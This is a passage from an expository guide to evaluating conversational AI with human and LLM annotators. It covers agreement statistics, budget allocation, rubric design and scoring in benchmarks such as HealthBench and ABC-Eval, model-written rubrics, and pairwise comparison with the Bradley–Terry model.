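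Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The kappa of 0.70 in the example above comes from only 100 replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. That range spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" on one scale and "discard" to "good" on another. James therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient.

### The case against relying on agreement alone

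If applied strictly, Krippendorff's scale would rule out most human evaluation of generated text. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), Amidei, Piwek and Willis reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from a decade of language generation conferences. Only 24 reported any agreement figure, and nine of those used a coefficient unsuited to their data. The average was 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 for alpha, all below the scale's minimum of 0.667.

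Amidei and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect annotators to give identical scores, because two people can hold different but equally valid opinions on whether a text is fluent or useful. They recommend reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient to show whether the annotators' scores rise and fall together.

Their largest example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which Krippendorff's scale would reject. The authors then computed gamma, a rank correlation. It considers pairs of items that both annotators scored differently, and compares the number of pairs they put in the same order (C) with the number they put in opposite orders (D):

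gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma averaged 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

The gap between 0.52 and 0.98 is partly due to how the two coefficients are calculated. Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, while gamma ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale. A weighted coefficient would probably have fallen between the two. Still, the annotators did differ consistently in severity, and a reader could not have seen this from kappa alone.

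In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018), the same researchers tested whether better instructions could remove the disagreement. They repeatedly revised guidelines for judging reading-comprehension questions. In the last round, seven annotators judged ten questions on four criteria. Agreement stayed below 0.67 on all four, and the lowest value was 0.11.

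The discussions afterwards revealed some of the reasons for the disagreement. British annotators disliked "what city" where they would have written "which city". The scrambled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to people who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers concluded that instructions strict enough to remove such differences could push developers towards unnatural language. However, some annotators had overlooked an error in a question, which had "Palace of Four Windows" where the text had "Winds". This oversight was a mistake rather than a difference of opinion, so the results don't show that all the remaining disagreement was legitimate.

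Krippendorff objected to using correlations to measure agreement between annotators. A correlation shows whether one annotator's scores follow from another's by a linear rule, Y = a + bX, but agreement requires Y = X. If one annotator's 2 means the same as another's 4, a reader can't tell from the score alone how good the reply was.

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, also take the opposite view from Amidei and colleagues. They regard disagreement as a sign that the task is badly designed or described, unless researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. In one of their examples, a study asked whether the statement "missiles explode" applies to some, most or all missiles. Annotators can differ because some think of missiles that actually explode and others of missiles' potential to explode, and the instructions could specify which is meant.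 When the scores will serve as gold labels, Oortwijn and colleagues want annotators to discuss their differences and revise the guidelines until agreement reaches 1.

Annotators can increase their agreement by discussing their disagreements. Amidei and colleagues cite a project in which three annotators reached an agreement of 0.94 on one criterion after three rounds, but note that another group might have settled on different answers. Agreement after discussion shows that these annotators now share an interpretation. Testing whether others would reach it requires new annotators working from the written guidelines.

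Whether annotators need to give the same scores or only rank replies the same way depends largely on what the scores are for. If every annotator scores equal numbers of replies from two systems, differences in severity cancel out when the systems are compared, and matching rankings may be enough. If a developer wants to claim that 80% of a system's replies are acceptable, severity matters a lot, because a stricter annotator would have produced a lower figure. If annotators rank the replies differently, the correlation between their scores will also be low, so switching to correlation doesn't make the data more reliable.

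It also helps to know whether annotators agree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends having people score some items again later, and found in a systematic review that language researchers rarely report the result. If an annotator gives the same unusual scores twice, they probably reflect a stable opinion, but random changes between scores are noise that the diversity of human language doesn't justify.

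### Agreement on items and precision about systems

The measures so far describe how well annotators agree about individual replies or conversations. An evaluator comparing two systems cares more about each system's average score, and the precision of that average also depends on how many conversations are scored. It can be precise even when annotators agree poorly, and with only ten conversations it can be imprecise even when they agree perfectly.

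Suppose conversations with one system differ in true quality with a variance of 0.25, and each rating adds an error with a variance of 0.75. If evaluators collect n conversations and k ratings of each, the standard error of the system's average is

SE = √(0.25/n + 0.75/(nk))

Adding conversations reduces both terms, while adding ratings per conversation reduces only the second. The table compares three ways to allocate 400 ratings. The last column gives the reliability of a single conversation's average score, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

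| Design | Standard error of the system's average | Reliability of one conversation's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 conversations, rated once | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 200 conversations, rated twice | 0.056 | 0.40 |
| 40 conversations, rated ten times | 0.090 | 0.77 |

The design with the most reliable scores for single conversations gives the least precise score for the system. Collecting many conversations is therefore better for ranking systems, while collecting more ratings of each conversation is better for finding and repairing particular bad ones.

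This calculation treats the errors as independent, so it requires many annotators spread evenly across the conversations. If one strict person rated all 400, that person's severity would lower every score and would not average out. The calculation also assumes that only ratings cost money. When someone has to chat with the system first, the most efficient number of ratings per conversation is

k = √(cost of a conversation / cost of a rating × error variance / conversation variance)

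If a conversation costs as much as three ratings, the variances above give k = √(3 × 3) = 3 ratings per conversation. Rating each conversation once is best only when conversations are cheap, such as when a developer already has thousands of logs.

Even when most conversations are rated only once, some need a second rating. With one rating each, evaluators can measure the total variance, here 1.00, but can't tell how much of it comes from the conversations and how much from the annotators. They also can't compute an agreement coefficient or notice that two annotators understand the rubric differently. Rating 300 conversations once and another 50 twice takes the same 400 ratings as rating 400 conversations once, and raises the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.052. Fifty pairs are enough for a rough estimate of agreement.

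Recent work suggests that the best way to divide a budget between items and ratings per item also depends on the metric. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated significance tests with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 100 ratings per item. Accuracy and similar metrics needed at least 2,500 ratings in total to reach statistical significance. Mean absolute error and a measure of the distance between distributions of answers needed only 1,000, but they required 100 ratings per item under one method of resampling the data and 40 under another, which leaves 10 or 25 items.

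The apparent contradiction with the table above comes from a difference in aims. Estimating an average score takes few ratings per item, whereas estimating how people's answers to an item are distributed takes many. A single rating can't show whether opinion on a reply is split. However, ten items are too few to represent the range of things people say to a general-purpose chatbot, so a significant result on them may not carry over to other conversations.

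Another way to save money is to vary the number of ratings per item. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which additional labels were likely to disagree with the majority and cancelled them before they were collected. On two image datasets, this removed over 35% of the repeat labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

That method suits questions with one correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. For a quality such as supportiveness, it would discard the ratings that reveal a difference of opinion. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticise the wider habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise. An evaluator who expects legitimate disagreement should keep the minority's ratings and report the spread of the scores as well as their average.

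## How scoring rubrics are written

Once evaluators know which dimensions matter, they have to tell annotators what earns each score. They can ask for one overall score, describe the levels of a scale for each dimension, list behaviours to look for, or write criteria for a single conversation.

### One exchange, four rubrics

Suppose a student writes, "I failed my chemistry exam after weeks of study, and I feel stupid. I also work until six every weekday." The agent replies, "I'm so sorry. That must hurt after so much work." The student asks what to do next, and the agent answers, "See your lecturer on Wednesday at two and go through the questions you got wrong." Reviewing the questions with the lecturer is sensible advice, but the student will be at work at that time.

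An evaluator could score this exchange with any of these rubrics:

- One overall score: "How good were the agent's replies, from 1 to 5?"
- A scale for each dimension: empathy earns 1 if the agent ignores the feeling, 2 if it offers general sympathy and 3 if it connects the feeling to its cause. Practical help earns 1 if the agent offers no next step, 2 if it offers one that doesn't suit the user's circumstances and 3 if it offers one that does.
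- A behaviour checklist: for each reply, the annotator marks whether the agent reacts appropriately to the user's emotions and whether it forgets something the user said.
- Criteria for this conversation: acknowledging the disappointment earns 4 points, suggesting a step the student can take outside working hours earns 6, and telling the student to give up chemistry costs 5.

| Rubric | Result | What the evaluator learns | What the evaluator can't tell |
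|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 3 out of 5 | How the exchange struck the annotator, including anything the rubric's writer didn't think of | Why the score isn't 5 |
| Scale for each dimension | Empathy 3 out of 3, practical help 2 out of 3 | The agent is better at sympathy than at advice | Which reply lowered the score |
| Behaviour checklist | Appropriate emotional reaction in 1 of 2 replies, forgotten information in 1 of 2 | Which reply went wrong, and how common such errors are | How serious the error is, since forgetting the user's favourite colour would count the same |
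| Criteria for this conversation | 4 out of 10 points | Whether the agent took the student's job into account | Whether the agent made a mistake the writer didn't foresee |

A holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores several criteria separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) favour analytic rubrics in *Autorubric*, which describes software for scoring with rubrics. Separate scores let an evaluator see which criteria annotators apply unreliably and which ones a system keeps failing.

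### ABC-Eval: a checklist tested against ratings

In 2022, Finch and colleagues tested whether a behaviour checklist works better than more familiar methods. Their checklist, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), has 16 yes-or-no labels, which annotators apply to every chatbot message. Some labels describe faults, such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said or getting a fact wrong. Others describe behaviour that may be good or neutral, such as reacting appropriately to an emotion or changing the topic.

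Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, and rated them afterwards. The conversations averaged 30 messages. Other annotators then scored all of them in four ways:

- with the 16 behaviour labels, message by message
- with ratings from 1 to 5 for each chatbot message, on the eight dimensions of Finch and Choi's earlier list
- with ratings from 1 to 5 for the whole conversation, on the same dimensions
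- by comparing two conversations on each dimension.

A second annotator scored 100 of the conversations again so that the researchers could measure agreement.

The checklist needed several rounds of revision. In the first pilot, annotators had to watch for four to nine labels at once and complained that they couldn't keep track of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. The researchers then divided the labels among more tasks, with one to four related labels each, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the gain came from having more annotators with a graduate education in the second group, but agreement among such annotators alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. Each pilot covered six or fewer conversations, so the exact figures are unreliable.

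Finch and colleagues also noticed that annotators kept making the same mistakes, and built practice sessions to correct them. For each task, they chose three real conversations and edited them to include clear and borderline examples of the labels. After labelling a practice conversation, an annotator received a list of every disagreement with the researchers' labels, with an explanation. The third conversation served as a test. To qualify, annotators could mislabel at most one message when looking for antisocial or incomprehensible replies, and at most two in the other six tasks.

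The researchers tried students, workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 125 annotators whom the company SurgeHQ had selected for good past work. Only the SurgeHQ group annotated the full set, because too few students participated and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the practice sessions used for screening.

Annotators agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most ratings or comparisons. But the paper describes practice sessions only for the behaviour labels, so some of the difference in agreement may come from training.

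Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency also generally predicted conversation quality better than the corresponding 1-to-5 scores did, and comparisons predicted it worst. Finch and colleagues measured quality by the students' own ratings of their conversations, which rules out a halo effect within one annotator. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, but displays of factual knowledge were poor ones.

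To test each measure's sensitivity, the researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed on it at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot (or per pair, for pairwise comparisons).

| Quality | Behaviour labels | Message ratings | Conversation ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Lack of empathy 5, empathetic 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency | Contradicts itself 5, repeats itself 3, contradicts the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
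| Knowledge | Wrong fact 6, correct fact 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant 2, ignores the user 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The behaviour labels did best on knowledge and mostly did well on emotion and consistency, but not on relevance. Their counts of detected differences may be somewhat too high, because the test used for them treats messages as independent, although messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. The counts also don't show whether the differences matter to users.

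Labelling a conversation took a median of 25.6 minutes with all 16 labels and 15.2 minutes with a smaller final set, compared with 19.9 minutes for message ratings and 2.8 minutes for conversation ratings. At $20 an hour, 400 conversations would cost about $2,000 to label with the final set and less than $400 to evaluate with conversation ratings. Finch and colleagues suggest that conversation ratings may still be the most economical way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

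The results about the chatbots themselves are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose the four systems in October 2021, and 15% to 20% of the replies violated common sense. If current chatbots rarely make such errors in small talk, the same labels would seldom separate two systems, and measuring agreement on them would take far more conversations. Antisocial replies were already so rare in this study that their label showed no differences between the chatbots. Four systems and one selected group of annotators are also too few to establish that checklists are better in general.

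### HealthBench: criteria for one conversation

A general checklist can't include a criterion such as "suggests a step outside working hours", because it makes sense only for the student with a job. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, uses criteria of this kind to score a system's replies to the last message in each of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ClinConsensus* that the median conversation has 11 criteria.

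Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the reply should do, and negative points penalise something it shouldn't. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score for the conversation is

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a clinician whose patient has haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting. A joint bleed hasn't stopped despite treatment, and the patient's blood pressure is falling. The medical assistant they tested recommended fluids and more clotting factor but didn't tell the clinician to call for help.

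| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earned −3 of 25 possible points, a score of −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the emergency team would have raised the total to 17 and the score to 0.68. The first two criteria cover nearly the same behaviour, one rewarding it and the other penalising its absence, so this one omission lowers the total by 20 points. That may be reasonable in an emergency, but someone reading only the point values would expect a difference of 10.

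Evaluators also treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for individual conversations. If a system scored −0.12 on one conversation and 0.60 on another, its average would be 0.30 under the first rule and 0.24 under the second. For the related test HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* (2026) limits only the final average to the reporting range, so harmful replies still lower the result. Two published scores are comparable only if both evaluators used the same rule.

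### How well physicians agreed

HealthBench also includes physicians' judgments on whether replies met criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In each case, usually two physicians judged whether one reply met one criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who said "met" that often at random would agree about 65% of the time. The raw agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a chance-corrected coefficient of roughly 0.37 when all criteria are pooled, which is "fair" by Landis and Koch's labels. The original HealthBench paper reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on the type of criterion. These figures are probably lower because the measure gives the rarer answer, "not met", as much weight as the common one.

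Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of their disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from particular cases. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and were divided on those in between.

Missing information was one of the few causes of disagreement between physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas could identify. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medical question itself was uncertain. Evaluators can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing clearer test conversations, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

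These judgments cover only 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on and that recur in many conversations. They can't show how well physicians would agree on the thousands of other criteria, each written for a single conversation.

### MultiChallenge: one question per conversation

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reduced the rubric for each conversation to a single yes-or-no question. The test has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, in which a system has to remember an instruction, recall a detail about the user, edit the right version of a text or avoid contradicting itself to please the user. In one, a man looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend is allergic to nuts, and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge has to say whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

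The person who wrote the question had already worked out which detail mattered, so the judge needs only the final reply to answer it. An LLM judge's verdicts matched those of experienced human raters about 37% of the time when it received the whole conversation and a general description of success, and about 94% of the time when it received the specific question.

People passed only about a quarter of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about three quarters of the time. Without the question, the judge agreed with them only 37% of the time, so it must have passed many replies that people failed. The judges were models from 2024, and a current model would probably detect more of the relevant details unaided.

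Someone has to write such questions, which takes time. A trained annotator needed 154 minutes to create one MultiChallenge conversation and its question from scratch, or 74 minutes when editing a language model's draft. Medical rubrics take even longer. Zheng and colleagues wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases and report that each case took a physician 8 to 16 hours, plus 2 to 4 hours for a colleague's review.

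### Anchors, levels and wording

An anchor describes what a particular score on a scale means. *Large Language Models for Patient Education in Cardiovascular Imaging* gives every score an anchor. For accuracy, a 2 means the reply has minor errors that don't substantially affect its correctness. *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care* uses a scale from 1 to 100 and anchors only the ends. For "empathy and understandability", 1 means "insensitive/confusing" and 100 means "empathetic/clear". Annotators have to decide for themselves what separates a 60 from a 70, and what score to give a reply that is clear but insensitive.

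Detailed anchors probably help most with qualities that are hard to observe. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which LLM judges scored the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online counselling sessions. When the judges received detailed guidelines tied to behaviour, their correlation with human ratings rose by an average of 24%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on whether counsellor and client liked each other. The best version's overall correlation was still only about 0.50. Human annotators might benefit less from such guidelines.

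Anchors also have to cover mixed cases, such as an assistant that does something excellent but fails a basic requirement. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants, an annotator should not give this assistant a 5, because each score includes the requirements of all lower scores.

Adding levels to a scale lets annotators record smaller differences but also gives them more chances to disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch had an LLM judge score 100 invented chatbot exchanges with known labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement coefficient was higher for naturalness, one of these four criteria, than for factual accuracy (0.72 versus 0.64). Neither the raw percentages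 nor the coefficients, which treat near misses differently, show which of the two is easier to judge.

A sensible rubric has as many levels as its writer can describe distinctly. If the writer can't say how a 3 differs from a 4, the extra level mostly adds noise. A middle level can still be useful when partial success is common. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion met in full, 0.5 for one met in part, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error on some of its dimensions. The negative score distinguishes a reply that gets a treatment wrong from one that omits it.

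Criteria are easier to apply when they describe something an annotator can find in the text. "Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences" is easier to check than "responds with suitable urgency". Each criterion should contain only one requirement. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a rubric that awards five points if the reply both answers the question and recommends professional advice, which leaves no correct mark for a reply that does only one of these.

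In *RubricBench*, a benchmark of rubrics (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote each criterion as a yes-or-no check. They saw only the user's request, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a reply they preferred. Criteria drafted from an existing reply can be corrected later. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a language model drafted criteria from a real doctor's reply. Physicians then reviewed them, and criteria that depended too closely on that doctor's wording were removed or revised.

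Better wording can remove only some of the disagreement between annotators. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgment, but whether a criterion called for one, together with two measures of length, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

### Turning marks into a score

After annotators mark the criteria, evaluators need a rule for combining the marks. The simplest is the share of criteria met, which counts every criterion equally. Zheng and colleagues use this rule for their 30 medical criteria and acknowledge that it ignores how serious different errors are. Weighting the criteria solves this problem, but someone must then decide how many minor strengths can make up for a major fault.

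Rubrics also differ in how they handle penalties. HealthBench divides a reply's total points by the positive points available, so a reply with enough penalties can score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores because a wrong answer with invented details misleads the user and is worse than no help. A rubric made up only of penalties has no positive points to divide by, so Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 1 and subtract the penalties incurred as a share of all possible penalties.

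With any weighted sum, good points can offset a serious fault. A gating rule prevents this by making the score depend on a condition. In the haemophilia case, an evaluator could give 0 to any reply without an emergency referral, whatever else it contains.

The strictest scoring rule passes a reply only if it meets every criterion. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports both the share of replies that meet all their criteria and the average share of criteria met. The two figures can differ greatly. If a system meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets 90% of the criteria on average but meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The share of replies that meet every criterion also falls as the rubric's writer adds criteria, even if the system is no worse.

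Zheng and colleagues chose a rule in between. A reply that meets s of the 30 criteria earns

credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21

A reply that meets nine criteria scores 0%, one that meets 20 scores 52%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The researchers set the threshold by having physicians answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians marked these answers, which met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria.

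This result also casts doubt on the criteria. Eleven language models met between 40% and 52% of them, while the physicians met 34%. The comparison is rough, because a language model marked the models' replies and physicians marked the physicians'. The models may have been more thorough, but a list of 30 requirements favours long replies that mention everything, and a doctor may have good reasons to write a short one. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and evaluators who use long checklists should at least check whether longer replies tend to score higher.

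Evaluators also need a rule for criteria that don't apply. In the exam exchange, the student's second message asked only what to do next. Marking "no" for the criterion "emotional reaction" would count a reasonable reply as a failure, so "not applicable" would be fairer. An annotator may also be unable to tell whether a reply meets a criterion, for example because the conversation breaks off.

The rule for scoring a criterion that doesn't apply can change the score considerably. Suppose a reply meets two of four equally weighted criteria and fails one, and the fourth doesn't apply. The score is 0.67 if the evaluator leaves the fourth out, 0.63 if it earns half credit and 0.50 if it counts as failed. Leaving a criterion out is usually best when it is irrelevant. It is riskier when annotators are unsure whether the reply meets the criterion, because a vague reply could then score well by giving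 them little to judge.

PatientAgentBench gives a conversation 4 out of 5 if it is too short for an annotator to judge its quality. An assistant whose conversations often end early would therefore get a good average score with little evidence of quality. Reporting how many conversations received this default score would let readers see when this happens.

### Rubrics written by language models

Writing criteria for each conversation takes people a long time, so many evaluators now have language models do it. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of replies with known human preferences. They chose difficult pairs, including some where the worse reply was longer or better formatted. LLM judges had to pick the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with one written by people.

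Gemini 3 Pro picked correctly 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with one written by humans. The other six models in this comparison scored 25 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Each model judged in the same way with both kinds of rubric, so the main problem with the models' own rubrics was the content of the criteria.

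The model-written rubrics missed important criteria and added needless ones. Across five methods of generating them, they covered only 26% to 54% of the criteria in the human-written rubrics, and 54% to 76% of their own criteria matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked for a program that would translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the reply to say that this wasn't realistic. The model-written rubric treated the task as feasible and required particular software libraries, so it favoured a reply that falsely claimed to handle everything.

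Some criteria missing from the human rubrics are useful, since people also overlook things. The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary requests because the study selected hard cases, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, generating more rubrics or asking for further revisions did little to help the models in the study.

Results since then suggest that models write better criteria with guidance. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model the rubrics for similar requests made its criteria more like those written by HealthBench's physicians. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated rubrics generated for a particular question and answer as more relevant than a fixed rubric (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5). In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), rubrics that a model wrote with experts' guidance tracked experts' scoring of financial research more closely than other methods on two of three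 benchmarks. On the third, where the experts' own rubrics listed many unrequested facts, another method did about equally well.

Consistency is a poor sign of quality in rubrics written by models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which rubrics from the same model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those of other models. A model that writes criteria and then applies them may score the wrong thing very consistently. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) gives an example from the grading of students' answers, in which the teachers' rubric counted the scientific questions a student had asked, but the model, which had no information about what the exercise was meant to teach, wrote a rubric that rewarded depth of understanding.

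*Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic method for improving rubrics, still recommends that experts always review the result. Reviewing a draft takes much less time than writing one, but the reviewer has to look for missing criteria as well as bad ones. It may help to write down the two or three most important requirements before reading the draft.

### Does a checklist leave out what is hard to see?

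Checklists may raise agreement by replacing a difficult question with an easy one. For example, two annotators will almost always agree on whether a reply contains the word "sorry", but the word's presence is weak evidence that the reply would comfort anyone.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose yes-or-no question was too hard for an LLM judge, which helps to explain the 94% agreement. In Zhang and colleagues' project, senior reviewers removed subjective and ambiguous criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checks favour what annotators can verify over nuance, especially in creative writing. Agreement figures from such projects don't apply to the material the researchers left out.

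But a checklist can include qualities that are difficult to judge. Two of ABC-Eval's labels record whether a reply reacts appropriately to someone's emotions, and labels of this kind predicted the users' own ratings better than empathy scores from 1 to 5 did. A checklist limited to superficial features should have predicted those ratings worse. Yes-or-no criteria don't guarantee agreement either, since physicians were still divided on more than a fifth of the cases in the HealthBench data.

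Evaluators can check a rubric by also collecting an independent overall rating of each reply. If people consistently prefer some replies to others that meet the same criteria, the rubric is missing a quality they value. Reading those replies side by side is a good way to find the next criterion, though some qualities may remain easier to recognise than to describe.

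## Rating one conversation or comparing two

Annotators can score a conversation on its own, as in most of the rubrics above, or compare it with others. Comparing can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, but it doesn't show whether any of the conversations is good.

### Four forms of judgment

Suppose several agents have each talked with the student who failed the exam. Annotators could judge these conversations in any of four ways.

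| Form | What the annotator does | What it assumes | System score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | Gives each conversation a whole number, such as 1 to 5 | Annotators use the numbers consistently, and the steps between them are equal | Average rating |
| Continuous rating | Moves a slider from 0 to 100, or scores a reply relative to a reference worth 100 | Annotators can judge how much better one reply is than another | Average, sometimes after taking logarithms |
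| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two conversations | Annotators can tell which is better, and choose at random when neither is | Share of comparisons won, or a strength calculated from the wins |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of several | Annotators can keep all of them in mind | (times best − times worst) / times shown |

A pairwise choice removes differences in severity, because a strict and a lenient annotator who rank two conversations the same way pick the same winner. Ratings can also drift over time. Smith, Hsu and colleagues found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) that their ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online.

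Best-worst choice gets more information from each question. With four conversations, naming the best and the worst settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

### From wins to strengths

The share of comparisons won is a fair score only if all systems face equally strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each system i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that the odds of i beating j are sᵢ to sⱼ:

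P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose system A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B beats C in 150 of 200. B's overall win rate is 70% (160 of 230) and A's is 67% (20 of 30), so B looks better even though it usually lost to A, because most of its wins came against C, a weak opponent.

The odds were 2 to 1 for A against B and 3 to 1 for B against C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 3 and A's is 6. The model predicts that A would beat C 6/7 of the time, or 86%, even though the two were never compared directly.

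Real results rarely fit together so neatly. If A and C then meet 30 times and A wins 24 (80%), no strengths reproduce all three results exactly. Evaluators instead choose the strengths that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing

ln L = Σ wᵢⱼ [ln sᵢ − ln(sᵢ + sⱼ)]

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. Setting the derivative for each sᵢ to zero gives

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

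Wᵢ is the total number of wins for i, and nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. The right-hand side is i's expected number of wins under the model, so the best strengths make every system's expected wins equal its actual wins. A computer can find these strengths by starting with equal values and repeatedly replacing each sᵢ with Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]. With C's strength fixed at 1, the solution is about 5.0 for A and 2.9 for B.

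The model cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also needs a chain of comparisons connecting all the systems. And if some annotators want sympathy while others want advice, the strengths depend on how many of each group took part.

### Three experiments

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested whether the form of judgment affects reliability. Three dialogue models replied to each of 50 Reddit conversations, and four groups of 40 crowdworkers judged the replies' readability and coherence. One group used a scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two scored each reply from 0 to 999 relative to a human reply. The human reply's value was always 100 for one group and was calculated by a formula for the other.

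| Result | Likert | Relative to 100 | Relative to a computed value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, ICC for consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, ICC for agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, ICC for consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, ICC for agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between readability and coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
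| Average time in minutes | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh's case against Likert scales is weak. They concluded that continuous scales are the most reliable and Likert scales the least, but Likert scales did worst only on the ICC for agreement, which counts differences in how severely annotators rate. Rankings can't show such differences because every annotator assigns the same set of ranks. On consistency, which ignores severity, the Likert scale did as well as ranking for readability and slightly better for coherence.

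The continuous scales may also have produced more agreement without measuring quality any better. Workers who used them gave readability and coherence very similar scores, and the researchers suspect that the reference value acted as an anchor, which would raise agreement by keeping everyone's scores close to the same number.

The coefficients probably measure the reliability of the average rating from all 40 workers, since both halves had lower coefficients when the researchers split each group by completion time. If so, by the Spearman–Brown formula, the ICC of 0.95 corresponds to only about 0.32 for a single worker, and 0.75 to about 0.07.

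*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a method for comparing whole conversations. Annotators see two conversations side by side, with the speaker to judge highlighted in each, and answer a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

The researchers first tried 13 question wordings on pairs in which a human was clearly better than a weak chatbot. For interestingness, agreement ranged from 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" to 86.7% for a question asking annotators to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring. But each wording had only about 20 annotators, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

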